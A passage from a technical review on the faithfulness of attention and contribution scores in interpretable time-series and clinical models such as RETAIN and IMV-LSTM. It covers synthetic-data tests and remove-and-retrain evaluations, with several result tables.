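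Correlated inputs are the other problem, and they affect the two models differently. Suppose dew point and air pressure carried exactly the same information, and IMV-Tensor learned the same forecast from each. Only the sum of their mixture weights would then affect the prediction or the training loss, so weights of 0.5 and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, or 0.1 and 0.5 would fit the data equally well.

The real variables are not exact copies, but Guo and colleagues explain their Beijing results similarly. They note that dew point and pressure are both related to air pollution and correlated with each other. In their explanation, one "Pressure" variable is enough for accurate forecasts, so it gets the high importance. If so, dew point may have low importance only because pressure already gives the model similar information.

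In RETAIN, two codes that always occur together affect the embedding only through the sum of their columns in W_emb. Their scores could be 0.5 and 0.5, or 5 and −4, with the same prediction. Choi and colleagues trained the embedding with a penalty on squared parameters. For a given sum, this penalty is smallest when the two columns are equal, so RETAIN should give exact duplicates equal scores, while IMV-LSTM may give all the credit to one. The data don't determine either split, and a reader can't tell from a single table of scores which inputs are interchangeable.

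### What an exact sum is still good for

Despite these gaps, RETAIN's scores show which inputs the final calculation used and with what sign, which an ordinary recurrent network does not. *Interpreting Deep Glucose Predictive Models for Diabetic People Using RETAIN* (2020) applies them to blood glucose forecasts, where there is no final σ, so the contributions plus the bias equal the forecast itself. Anyone can check the sum and look for readings that shouldn't have been used. The paper also divides the absolute contributions by their total, so that positive and negative values don't cancel when it averages over many forecasts. These shares are easier to summarise, but they no longer show direction or add up to the forecast.

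Holding the weights fixed is also reasonable, if one says so. Jain and Wallace defend it as the natural choice for their gradients, which then measure how much the output changes when a word changes slightly and the attention on it stays as shown in the heat map. It is a mistake to read the result as the effect of changing a patient's data.

There are conditions under which the two answers come close. Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a method that deletes random words from a text and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions. For long texts in which no word has a dominant weight, they proved that a word's LIME score is approximately proportional to

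W(αₜvₜ − α′ₜv′ₜ)

where vₜ is the word's value vector, and the primes mark the weight and value of the placeholder that replaces a deleted word. If the placeholder adds little, this is nearly the word's own term in the sum, as in RETAIN's contribution score. With many words, deleting one hardly changes the weights on the rest. RETAIN lacks that protection, because its recurrent networks let one visit change the weights on many others, and the average patient in the Sutter data had only about 54 visits over eight years.

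Attention weights can also help predict the effect of removing parts of a model's input. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains a simple model to do this from a language model's attention weights. It performs about as well as a method that uses much more computation to carry out removals for each example. But the paper calls attention an "imperfect proxy" because the weights miss effects that arise only when inputs act together. Such effects are also lost when one visit changes the weight on another.

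*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) argues that a developer who wants to know which inputs mattered should use saliency methods and has no compelling reason to use attention. With RETAIN, a developer can use both, because the software that trains the model can also compute its full derivative. The difference between the full derivative and the direct term shows how much the direct term leaves out for each code and patient. If that difference is small throughout, the contribution scores at least describe how the model responds to small changes in its inputs.

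### Designs that come closer to a guarantee

The surest way to make a reading's contribution equal its effect is to use coefficients that don't depend on the input. DLinear, which is essentially one linear map from past values to future ones, does this. If a reading changes by 2 and its coefficient is 0.5, the forecast changes by 1, whatever the other readings are. The drawback is lower accuracy: Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* that DLinear's squared error was 18% higher than their own model's across five datasets, and 47% higher on one of them.

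Neural additive models, which use one small network per input, keep this guarantee but allow nonlinear effects. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) classifies them as inherently explainable. IMV-Tensor is close to this design, but the guarantee doesn't hold because its mixture weights depend on the input. If the weights were constant, it would be an additive model over whole series, and replacing one variable's history would change the output by exactly πₖ times the change in that variable's forecast.

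In *PatchDecomp*, Tomioka and Yoshimura (2026) cut each series into patches, such as 24-hour blocks, and encode each patch separately. A single attention layer then combines the patches, and only linear steps follow, so the forecast splits exactly into one contribution per patch. They argue that these contributions explain a forecast more directly than an attention map does. Unlike in RETAIN, a patch can't change another patch's attention score, but it can still change that patch's weight through the softmax. It also affects the mean and standard deviation that the model uses to rescale the whole window.

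Zheng and colleagues object that existing interpretable forecasters offer "no guarantee" that their visible structure reflects what the forecast depends on. Their alternative, IB-Forecast, first removes each series' level, scale and regular daily or weekly pattern. A gate network then selects some of the remaining patches, about 14 to 20% of the input, and the forecast uses only those.

They tested each model's explanation of its own forecasts in two ways. Deleting the top-ranked inputs should change the forecast a lot, and keeping only those inputs should change it very little. They divided each change by the change from blanking out all the inputs, then subtracted the second ratio from the first, so a score near 1 is good. ETTh1 and ETTm1 are datasets of measurements from electricity transformers.

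| Model | ETTh1 | ETTm1 | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.950 | 0.923 | 0.848 |
| DLinear | 0.387 | 0.521 | 0.838 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.211 | −0.165 | 0.408 |
| TFT | −1.478 | −0.347 | 0.420 |

On ETTh1, keeping only the inputs that TFT ranked highest moved its forecast 2.3 times as far as removing all of them, which is a serious failure for its selection and attention weights. The comparison is weaker evidence against PatchDecomp, because DLinear also scores well below 1 on two datasets even though its explanation is exact. DLinear's influence is spread over the whole window, so no small set of inputs can reproduce its forecast. The test therefore measures how concentrated a model's influence is as well as whether the explanation is right. IB-Forecast is the only one of the four models trained to rely on few inputs.

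Its guarantee is also conditional. A closed patch can't enter the final calculation, but the gate network uses every patch, open or closed, to determine which to open. Changing a closed patch may therefore open or close others and alter the forecast, even if the level, scale and regular pattern stay the same. RETAIN has the same gap, though its weights aren't limited to 0 or 1.

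## Synthetic data where the right answer is known

The equations show that RETAIN's and IMV-LSTM's scores can mislead, but not how often they do so in trained models. To find out, researchers train a network on synthetic series generated by a known rule and check whether its weights identify the variables and time steps in that rule.

Suppose each series is the average of its own values three and seven steps earlier, plus noise. A network that forecasts one of these series should put most of its variable attention on that series and most of its temporal attention on lags 3 and 7. If it doesn't, either the weights don't reflect how the network makes its forecasts, or the network has learned something other than the rule.

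### Ten datasets and four networks

Barić and colleagues generated ten datasets of this kind, most with two to five series and 20,000 time steps. They added random noise to eight of the datasets, at 30% of the steps. Each network input was a window of ten steps, long enough to include every value the rules use.

Besides IMV-LSTM and DA-RNN, they tested seq2graph and TCDF. Seq2graph is a recurrent network that weights the time steps within each series and then the series themselves. TCDF is a convolutional network that learns one fixed weight per input series and sets small weights to zero.

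They concluded that most of the networks forecast well but often had the wrong weights. For example, one dataset has two series, each of which depends only on the other's past. The squared error of seq2graph was 0.00032, not far above the 0.00024 of IMV-LSTM and DA-RNN, yet its weights favoured the first series whichever one it was forecasting. TCDF's weights made a single series the driver of both, the first in 70% of training runs and the second in 30%. Only IMV-LSTM learned to favour the other series in both forecasts, and the pattern was weak. This dataset can't test DA-RNN's weights, because DA-RNN gives no weight to the target's own past and the one remaining series always gets a weight of 1.

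In the dataset where each of five series depends only on its own past, seq2graph's average weights all lay between 0.18 and 0.22. Equal weights would be 0.2, and the weights varied by about 0.05 between runs, so they contain no detectable information about which series matters. But seq2graph forecast badly, with an error of 0.011 against 0.0018 for IMV-LSTM, so it may not have learned the rule. TCDF's weights never pointed to a wrong series in this dataset, but for one of the five series they pointed to no driver in 90% of runs.

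DA-RNN's weights were nearly uniform on a dataset where one series drives all the others. Barić and colleagues count this as a failure, but the rule that generates the data makes that less certain. One of the driven series is the driver delayed by nine steps, and the rest are weighted averages of the driver's past values. All five series therefore contain overlapping information, and a network could make a reasonable forecast from several of them. If DA-RNN did so, uniform weights would describe the network more accurately than weights concentrated on the driver.

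IMV-LSTM was the only network whose variable weights matched the rule on most datasets. Barić and colleagues trained it only three times on most datasets, and they judged the match by comparing heat maps with the rule, without computing a score. A match therefore means that the largest weights were in roughly the right places. The weights could not have reproduced every coefficient, because one of the rules has a coefficient of −1 and attention weights are never negative. Barić and Horvatić give this as a reason for using signed coefficients in DCIts.

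### The series that switches rules

IMV-LSTM's weights failed on a dataset with four series, numbered 0 to 3. Series 0 and 3 depend on their own pasts. What happens to the other two depends on the value of series 0 five steps earlier:

| Value of series 0 five steps ago | Series 1 copies | Series 2 copies |
|---|---|---|
| above ½ | series 0, five steps ago | series 0, four steps ago |
| ½ or below | series 3, two steps ago | series 3, four steps ago |

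IMV-LSTM's weights were right for series 0 and 3. For series 1 and 2, they pointed to each series' own past, which the rule doesn't use.

IMV-LSTM's forecast error averaged 0.258 over the four series, compared with 0.250 for ES-RNN, which sees only the past of the series it is predicting. So IMV-LSTM got no measurable benefit from seeing the other series, as one would expect if it relied on each series' own past. Its weights may well reflect how the network makes its predictions, even though they don't match how the data were generated.

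The switch does seem learnable, since DCIts later had about a tenth of IMV-LSTM's error on this dataset. Barić and Horvatić had adjusted the generating process by then, so their figures aren't strictly comparable with those from 2021.

### Temporal weights that lean to one end

The temporal weights did worse than the variable weights. In the dataset where each series depends on its own past, the rule uses lags 3 and 7, but IMV-LSTM's weights were larger towards the end of the window and seq2graph's towards the beginning. Barić and colleagues found this bias towards one end or the other across all the datasets. They also found it in DA-RNN, and suspect that the recurrent layers cause it.

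That is consistent with these weights multiplying hidden states. By the last step of the window, a hidden state can already hold the values from three and seven steps earlier, so a network can put all its temporal attention on the last state and still follow the rule exactly. Someone who read the weights as lags would wrongly conclude that the latest readings mattered most, although the rule doesn't use them.

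Recurrence may not be the only cause. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes importance scores for transformers trained on series with known causal links. The scores tend to be higher for the most recent time steps even when the true causes lie further back. The paper attributes this largely to self-attention, which makes a model more likely to focus on recent steps, and to the masking that stops the model from looking ahead.

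Barić and colleagues also simulated a 10 × 10 grid of magnetic spins, each of which interacts only with its four neighbours, and trained IMV-LSTM to predict every spin's next state. Its variable weights were largest for the nearest neighbours, which is impressive given that there were 100 series to choose from. For the spins that mattered, its temporal weights were largest at the last time step, which was the true lag. But IMV-LSTM's temporal weights are often largest near the end of the window anyway, so this dataset can't show whether the model learned the lag or its weights happened to match it.

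### Good forecasts by another route

The most revealing of the ten datasets uses the logistic map, a simple formula that can produce anything from a constant to chaos. The three series follow

x₀(t) = r x₀(t−3) (1 − x₀(t−3))

x₁(t) = r x₁(t−5) (1 − x₁(t−5))

x₂(t) = ½ x₀(t−3) + ½ x₁(t−5)

and the number r determines how they behave. Barić and colleagues show IMV-LSTM's variable weights for three values of r.

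| r | Behaviour of the first two series | IMV-LSTM's variable weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | settle at a constant | entirely wrong |
| 3.55 | cycle through several values | closer to the rule |
| 3.56996 | chaotic | nearly right for the first two series, wrong for the third |

For r = 1.5, every series settles at ⅓, since 1.5 × ⅓ × ⅔ = ⅓. A network can then forecast any series perfectly by copying another or by always predicting ⅓, so training does not favor weights that match the formula. For low values of r, IMV-LSTM's error was practically zero although its weights bore no relation to the formula. In the chaotic case, its weights for the third series were wrong, yet its average error was only 0.00009.

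The main limit of synthetic tests is that a network can forecast accurately without using the rule that generated the data. When it does, weights that don't match the rule may still describe the network correctly. A match doesn't prove that the weights describe the network correctly either, but if an accurate network's weights match the rule on many datasets, it is unlikely that the network is doing something else.

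Barić and colleagues suggest that IMV-LSTM's weights become more accurate as the data become more complex, because a network can forecast easy data without learning the rule that generated them. The results for the logistic map and the spins support this, but those for the switching series don't. For the spins, the pattern of weights was more blurred at low temperatures, when the spins rarely changed. The weights may instead match the rule when the rule is the only good way to forecast and the network manages to learn it.

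Real monitoring data may often resemble the easy case, because many vital signs barely change from one hour to the next. Copying the last value then gives a fair forecast, and a network's weights may reveal little about how the variables affect one another.

### RETAIN and the moment of change

Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, tested RETAIN on synthetic data as a rival to their own post-hoc method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time). FIT asks how much of the latest change in a model's prediction a new reading can account for by itself. If pₜ is the prediction after all the readings at time t, pₜ₋₁ the one before them, and pₛ the one with only reading S added, the score is

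I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ pₛ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are equal. FIT computes pₛ by drawing plausible values for the other readings from a separate model of the data and averaging the resulting predictions.

Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death rises from 20% to 60% in an hour. The first term is 0.38. If the new heart rate alone would have raised the risk to 60%, the second term is 0 and heart rate scores 0.38. If the new blood pressure alone would have raised it to 30%, the second term is 0.19 and blood pressure scores 0.38 − 0.19 = 0.19. In an hour when the prediction doesn't change, the first term is 0, so no reading can have a positive score, however much the prediction depends on it.

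Tonekaboni and colleagues used three synthetic datasets, each with three variables:

- In the Spike data, all three variables have random spikes, and the label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular variable. The only important input is that spike.
- In the State data, a hidden state switches between two values and determines which of two variables sets the probability of the label. The important input is the variable in use, but only at the moment when the state changes.
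- The Switch-Feature data work in the same way with three hidden states and smoother series.

They scored each method by its AUC, here the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen important input above a randomly chosen unimportant one.

| Method | Spike | State | Switch-Feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.798 | 0.720 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.565 | 0.545 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.482 | 0.529 |
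| RETAIN | 0.249 | 0.510 | 0.521 |

RETAIN performed about as well as guessing on two datasets and much worse on the third. Its Spike result also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.168.

The definition of "important" in the State and Switch-Feature data favours FIT, which marks a variable as important only when the prediction changes. Tonekaboni and colleagues themselves say that attention and gradient methods can identify the right variable in each state, but score lower because they keep highlighting it until the next state change. Continued highlighting isn't a mistake if the reader wants to know what the current prediction depends on.

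This can't be the whole explanation, though. A method that gave the variable in use a score of 1 at every time step and the other two a score of 0 would have an AUC of about 0.83, which is higher than FIT's. Moments of change are rare, so about two thirds of the unimportant inputs would rank below the important ones and the remaining third would tie with them, which gives ⅔ + ⅙ when ties count as half. RETAIN's AUC of 0.510 therefore means that its scores did little to separate the variable in use from the other two.

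The scores also explain different networks. FIT and the other post-hoc methods explained one recurrent network, which had learned the Spike task almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. RETAIN's scores explain RETAIN itself, which was trained separately. A poor score could mean that RETAIN never learned the task, or it could come from the problem found in the equations, where an input acts by changing α and β and other inputs get the credit. The ranking alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

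The same mismatch affects the test on hospital data. Tonekaboni and colleagues trained a recurrent network to predict deaths from 22,988 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-III, removed the readings that each method ranked highest, and measured how much the network's AUC fell. When they removed readings scored above the 95th percentile, the AUC fell by 0.046 for FIT and 0.020 for RETAIN. When they removed the top 50 readings from patients whose risk had changed sharply, it fell by 0.133 for FIT and 0.032 for RETAIN. RETAIN had the smallest drop of all the methods in both tests, although in the first test the gap between it and several others was smaller than its margin of error (0.014).

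So RETAIN's scores are a poor guide to what a different network relies on. This matters to anyone who plans to use RETAIN to explain another network, but it is little evidence about whether the scores reflect what RETAIN itself relies on. The choice of patients in the second test also favors FIT, which is designed to detect changes in risk.

RETAIN does have an advantage in speed. It took 0.45 seconds to score a batch of 200 hospital patients, and FIT took 353.

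### How later benchmarks changed the result

In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) objected to which inputs the State data marks as important. They argued that because the label always depends on exactly one variable, that variable should count as important at every time step. They reran the experiment with this change, using their own post-hoc method, Dynamask, which searches for a small set of inputs that is enough to reproduce a prediction.

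Dynamask had an AUC of 0.93, integrated gradients 0.91, and every other method, RETAIN and FIT included, 0.85 or less.

They also measured precision and recall. After rescaling each method's scores to run from 0 to 1, they marked every input that scored above a threshold as important. Precision is the share of marked inputs that are important, and recall is the share of important inputs that are marked. They averaged both over all thresholds. *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (Enguehard, 2023) and *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) used precision and recall to test newer methods alongside RETAIN.

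| Study and dataset (precision / recall) | RETAIN | FIT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crabbé and van der Schaar, State | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.78 |
| Enguehard, State | 0.65 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| Liu and colleagues, State | 0.52 / 0.21 | 0.45 / 0.59 | 0.93 / 0.34 |
| Liu and colleagues, Switch-Feature | 0.93 / 0.33 | 0.48 / 0.43 | 0.91 / 0.44 |

FIT no longer has a large lead over RETAIN on these two measures. In the 2021 results the two have about the same precision, and in the later results RETAIN has higher precision but lower recall. RETAIN's precision is 0.93 on the Switch-Feature data, where its 2020 performance was close to guessing. Integrated gradients scores higher than RETAIN on both measures in every row except the last, where its precision is slightly lower.

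These numbers are less reliable than they look. In the State data, one in three inputs is important, so marking inputs at random would give a precision of 0.33. RETAIN's 0.42 in the first row is only slightly better. Enguehard traced some differences from the 2021 results to problems in Dynamask's original code. In the State row from Liu and colleagues, RETAIN's precision has a standard deviation of 0.16 over five runs.

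Recall also depends on how a method spreads out its scores. Suppose inputs A and B are important and C is not. One method scores them 1, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them 1, 0.1 and 0. Both rank the inputs perfectly, but at a threshold of 0.5 the first has a recall of 100% and the second 50%. RETAIN's low recall may therefore come from a few very large scores and many small ones. That would make its heat maps harder to read, but the ranking could still be right.

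Some later comparisons omit RETAIN. *TIMING* (2025) tests a new variant of integrated gradients against 13 other methods on the State and Switch-Feature data, and none of the 13 is an attention model. *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026) cites RETAIN among the models presented as interpretable and argues that attention weights are not generally reliable explanations. It bases this on the wider debate that includes Jain and Wallace's work on text, and adds that attention in time series models operates on learned vectors that need not match the concepts experts use.

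### Silent failures in accurate models

Most of these experiments use recurrent networks, whose hidden states might be responsible for the bad weights. Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested attention without recurrence. Their inputs were unordered sets of 250 items, and their networks encoded each item separately before taking a weighted average, so each weight applied to an encoding that contained information from only one item.

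Each network had to answer one of three questions about a set of items: whether it contained any item of type 1, whether it contained both type 1 and type 2, or whether it contained exactly one of the two types. The items were random vectors, images of handwritten digits or measurements of single cells from breast tumours, which made nine tasks in all. For each task, Haab and colleagues chose the five most accurate network designs, trained each design 100 times from different random starting points, and computed the chance that a relevant item received more attention than an irrelevant one.

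The average score was between 0.69 and 0.84 on eight tasks and 0.59 on the other, so attention usually favored the right inputs. But in 22 of the 45 designs, at least a tenth of the training runs scored below 0.65. Haab and colleagues call these "silent failures" because accuracy does not reveal them. On the simplest task with random vectors, every run classified all the validation sets correctly, but the scores of two runs of the same design differed by up to 0.74. The correlation between accuracy and the quality of the weights was between −0.03 and 0.12 on seven of the nine tasks.

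Here too, the network's rule may differ from the data's rule. If a set has many items of type 1, a network could answer correctly by attending to a few of them and ignoring the rest. This would lower the score without making the weights unfaithful. It is a less convincing explanation for the worst runs, in which the few items with high attention were not always relevant.

As a remedy, Haab and colleagues train several networks and average their attention weights. The table shows the share of cases that scored 0.65 or lower for single networks and for groups of 20.

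| Task | Single network | 20 runs of one design | 20 runs of several designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors, both types | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Random vectors, exactly one type | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, both types | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Tumour cells, both types | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

With several designs, failures disappeared on seven of the nine tasks. Averaging should help show which items matter in the data, since the quirks of single runs tend to cancel out, but it is less useful for explaining one deployed network. If that network relies on an unusual shortcut, an average over 20 others won't show it.

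Even a few repeated runs would be a useful check for recurrent networks. Barić and Horvatić train DCIts several times and keep only coefficients whose average is at least 1.95 times their standard deviation between runs. An equivalent test for attention would compare each weight with the uniform value instead of zero. Seq2graph's weight of 0.22 would fail this test because it exceeds the uniform value of 0.2 by less than half a standard deviation.

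### When the model's own rule is known

Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided the problem of alternative routes by testing explanations on a formula instead of a trained network. The formula sums the squares of a few chosen entries in a grid of 50 variables and 50 time steps. No other entry can affect the output, so it is known exactly which entries the model uses. Dynamask had a recall of 0.58 when few variables mattered and 0.68 when few time steps did, while the other methods had between 0.14 and 0.16. All the methods had almost perfect precision.

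Researchers can't use this test on RETAIN or IMV-LSTM, because these models produce weights only for their own predictions, not for a given formula. Researchers can only estimate a trained network's rule by changing its inputs.

*TIMING* compares two standards for explanations on the Switch-Feature data: how well they match the data's rule, and how much the network's predictions change when the highest-ranked inputs are removed. The method from Liu and colleagues matched the rule better than integrated gradients did, with a recall of 0.85 against 0.43 and slightly higher precision. But removing the inputs it ranked highest changed the predictions less, by a total of 0.158 against 0.196.

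This doesn't prove that the network had learned a different rule. Under the data's rule, the variable in use is important whatever its value, but the effect of replacing it with zero depends on that value. The probability of a positive label in these data is σ(x), so replacing x = 3 with zero lowers the probability from 95% to 50%, while replacing x = 0.05 lowers it from 51% to 50%. A network that followed the rule perfectly would show the same difference.

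To settle most of these doubts about IMV-LSTM and RETAIN, one could train each network on synthetic data, change one series in its input window, and check whether the forecast moves in proportion to the importance that the network reports. In the logistic-map data with r = 1.5, for example, this test would show which series, if any, IMV-LSTM was copying. Barić and colleagues instead compared IMV-LSTM's weights only with the rule that generated the data, and Tonekaboni and colleagues removed RETAIN's top-ranked inputs from a different network.

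## Removing the inputs ranked as important

When the true rule linking inputs to outcomes is unknown, as it is with real records, researchers test a network's weights by deleting the inputs they rank highest and measuring how much prediction accuracy falls. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall more than it does when the same number of inputs is deleted at random.

### With and without retraining

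The quickest test replaces the top-ranked readings with zero or an average value and runs the trained network again without retraining it. This measures how much those readings influence the output, but some of the change may occur because the altered records don't resemble the training data.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large that share can be. They blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in a standard collection of photographs. The accuracy of a network trained on intact photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained from scratch on the blanked photographs reached 63.53%. Most of the information had survived, so the first network failed mainly because the blanked photographs looked unlike its training data.

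Their alternative is remove and retrain, or ROAR. For each ranking, they replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of inputs in both the training and the test data, trained new networks and measured their accuracy. A steeper fall in accuracy means a better ranking. The test measures predictive usefulness, because accuracy falls only if the replaced inputs held information that the remaining ones lack.

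Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one that produced the ranking. They argue that if accuracy drops, the deleted inputs were very likely informative to the original network too. If it doesn't drop, the ranking may be poor, or other inputs may have supplied the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes removal without retraining as a measure of a particular model, and ROAR, which retrains, as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features.

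Hooker and colleagues defended retraining with an artificial dataset that also shows why removing inputs with and without retraining can give different results. Only four of its 16 inputs carry information about the label, and they tested a ranking that puts the other twelve on top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, it didn't fall until the twelve were gone and informative inputs were being removed. Hooker and colleagues count the first result as an error of the test. But all 16 inputs share a noise signal, and a linear model can use the twelve to estimate that noise and subtract it from the other four. Removing the twelve therefore changes the trained model's output, even though a new model can predict the label without them.

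### IMV-LSTM on half its variables

Guo and colleagues (2019) removed the half of the variables that each model ranked lowest, instead of those it ranked highest. They then retrained the model on the remaining variables and compared its error with the original one. They also retrained IMV-LSTM on the half of the variables with the strongest Pearson correlation with the target. The table gives root-mean-square errors with all the variables and then with half.

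| Model and ranking | PM2.5 | PLANT | SML |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMV-Tensor, own importance vector | 24.29 → 24.12 | 156.32 → 157.64 | 0.009 → 0.007 |
| IMV-Tensor, correlation | 24.29 → 24.84 | 156.32 → 161.98 | 0.009 → 0.013 |
| IMV-Full, own importance vector | 24.47 → 24.32 | 157.32 → 162.14 | 0.015 → 0.015 |
| DA-RNN, attention | 25.31 → 25.09 | 163.29 → 171.30 | 0.019 → 0.026 |
| RETAIN, contribution scores | 31.12 → 49.25 | 250.69 → 226.38 | 0.048 → 0.060 |

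IMV-Tensor lost almost no accuracy, so its importance vector picks out a set of variables that is enough for a good forecast. The comparison with the correlation ranking is the most informative, because the model is the same and only the ranking differs. IMV-Tensor's own ranking did better on all three datasets, clearly on PLANT and SML but by less than two standard errors on PM2.5.

The test does not include a randomly chosen half of the variables for comparison. Variables chosen by correlation, which ignores the network, raised the error by only 2% on PM2.5 and 4% on PLANT, so many different halves might do nearly as well. On SML, the cut-off is also close to arbitrary because the importance values below the three dominant variables are nearly tied, with 0.01634 for the eighth variable and 0.01609 for the ninth. The SML test therefore mostly shows that the top three belong in the set.

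The results for RETAIN are harder to interpret. On PM2.5, its error rose by 58%, exceeding that of ARIMAX with all the variables. This could be because RETAIN's ranking dropped the pollution series' own past, but Guo and colleagues list its rankings only for the other datasets. On PLANT, RETAIN's error fell by 10% with half its variables removed. This is little evidence that its contribution scores are good, because a model that improves with fewer variables was using the full set badly.

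Each ranking except the one based on correlation was also used to choose inputs only for the model that produced it. The rankings disagree sharply. On SML, IMV-LSTM ranks room humidity first of 17 variables, RETAIN ranks it next to last and DA-RNN ranks it last. Giving IMV-Tensor the top half of RETAIN's ranking would have separated the quality of the ranking from the quality of the model.

### Intensive-care data with the top readings removed

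Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test of IMV-LSTM's attention in *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset*, the journal version of the MIMIC-IF study. They predicted deaths in hospital from the first 24 hours of 43,005 intensive-care stays, using 164 variables per hour, or 3,936 values per patient.

IMV-LSTM's AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections) was 0.955, against 0.938 for an ordinary LSTM. The gap was wider on AUPRC, at 0.769 against 0.660. AUPRC averages precision (the share of flagged patients who die) over all levels of recall (the share of deaths that the model flags). When deaths are rare, a high AUPRC is harder to reach than a high AUROC. Giving each variable its own row evidently did not reduce accuracy here.

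They then ranked every cell of every patient's record by the network's attention, by each of 11 methods external to the network, and at random. For each ranking, they replaced the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of cells with the variable's average, retrained IMV-LSTM each time, and plotted its accuracy against the share of cells replaced. The area under this curve is smaller when accuracy falls early, so a smaller area indicates a better ranking.

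| Ranking of the cells | Area, AUPRC | Area, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ArchDetect | 0.382 | 0.805 |
| Feature ablation | 0.408 | 0.830 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.465 | 0.863 |
| IMV-LSTM's attention | 0.533 | 0.892 |
| Plain gradients | 0.566 | 0.884 |
| Random | 0.669 | 0.915 |
| Occlusion | 0.684 | 0.920 |

ArchDetect, the best method, puts one measurement at a time into an otherwise blank record and scores it by how far the output moves per unit of change. Attention scores 47% of the way from random to ArchDetect on AUPRC, but only 21% on AUROC. It beats six of the 11 outside methods on AUPRC and three on AUROC. Attention therefore gives some information about which readings help to predict death, but several outside methods rank the same network's readings better.

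Meng and colleagues report these areas without error margins. Feature ablation came second but occlusion, itself a form of ablation, did worse than chance, which suggests that details of the set-up matter a good deal.

### Repeated values and the shape of what goes missing

The random ranking is also a weaker baseline than it looks, because many values repeat across hours. Meng and colleagues filled gaps with the patient's previous or next measurement, so one lactate result can fill many hours of the grid. Age, sex, existing illnesses and other fixed facts account for 42 of the 164 variables and appear in all 24 hours. Deleting 90% of the cells at random leaves at least one of the 24 copies of a patient's age with probability 1 − 0.9²⁴, or 92%, and a retrained network can read the age from that copy.

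Deleting whole variables would remove far more information than deleting individual values at random, even if the variables were also chosen at random. IMV-LSTM's variable attention gives a variable the same mixture weight at every hour, so rankings derived from it should tend to remove a variable's repeated values together, which may explain some of its lead over the random ranking. Deleting whole variables in random order would have been a fairer control.

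Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found this effect in images. They deleted half of each bird photograph, either as scattered pixels or as one randomly placed rectangle. After retraining, accuracy was 71% with scattered pixels deleted and 28% with the rectangle deleted. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle is a much better explanation, although neither pattern was derived from the network.

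Song and colleagues then blurred the importance maps of various methods. Blurring uses neither the image nor the network, so it can't add information about how the network decides. But in a 2026 version of the paper, one kind of blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another kind did so in 74. They recommend reporting how blurred each map is alongside its score. They tested only images, but when hourly values repeat, a ranking that is smooth over time could also score better without revealing more about the network.

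Their objection weakens the claim that attention beats a random ranking in the hospital test more than it weakens the claim that attention trails other methods. ArchDetect, one of those other methods, scores each cell separately, so its design doesn't cause all copies of a value to be deleted together.

Repeated information can also make a correct ranking look wrong, because removing the top-ranked inputs may not reduce accuracy. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example of a film review with the words "great" and "liked". A network may rely on "great" alone, but if that word is masked and the network is retrained, it can use "liked" instead. Their solution, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the words, retrains the network, computes a new ranking from it and repeats. If the retrained network relies on "liked", a faithful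 ranking will put that word near the top, and the next round will mask it.

They applied this test to LSTMs that read text in both directions and put attention on the hidden states. The score is the area between two accuracy curves, one for masking words at random and one for masking them in ranked order. It is 0 if the ranking is no better than random and 100 if accuracy drops immediately to its level with every word masked.

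| Text | Attention | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital notes, diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 11.4 |
| Hospital notes, anaemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 4.9 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.8 | 3.1 | 32.5 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 15.7 | 7.6 | 37.8 |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 36.5 | 18.7 | −13.9 |

Attention was among the best measures on every task except SST, a better result than in the hospital test, so attention on mixed hidden states can still find useful inputs. But the margins vary too much by task to conclude that it would also do so in a network for vital signs. Madsen and colleagues also point out that every round uses a new network, so the test evaluates an architecture rather than one trained model.

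Retraining has another weakness, called class leakage. Suppose a ranking marks lactate as important mainly in patients who die. If those lactate values are replaced with the average, a retrained network can learn that the replacement value means death. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) found that when deleted inputs were filled with a fixed value, as Meng and colleagues did, the pattern of deletions revealed a great deal about the class. It proposed a corrected test, ROAD. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a ranking look worse than it is but not better, because it keeps accuracy up after inputs are removed. ROAD still tends to favor blurred maps. In tests by Song and colleagues, blurring improved the average ROAD result in 76 of 81 comparisons on bird images and 78 of 81 on other images.

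### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

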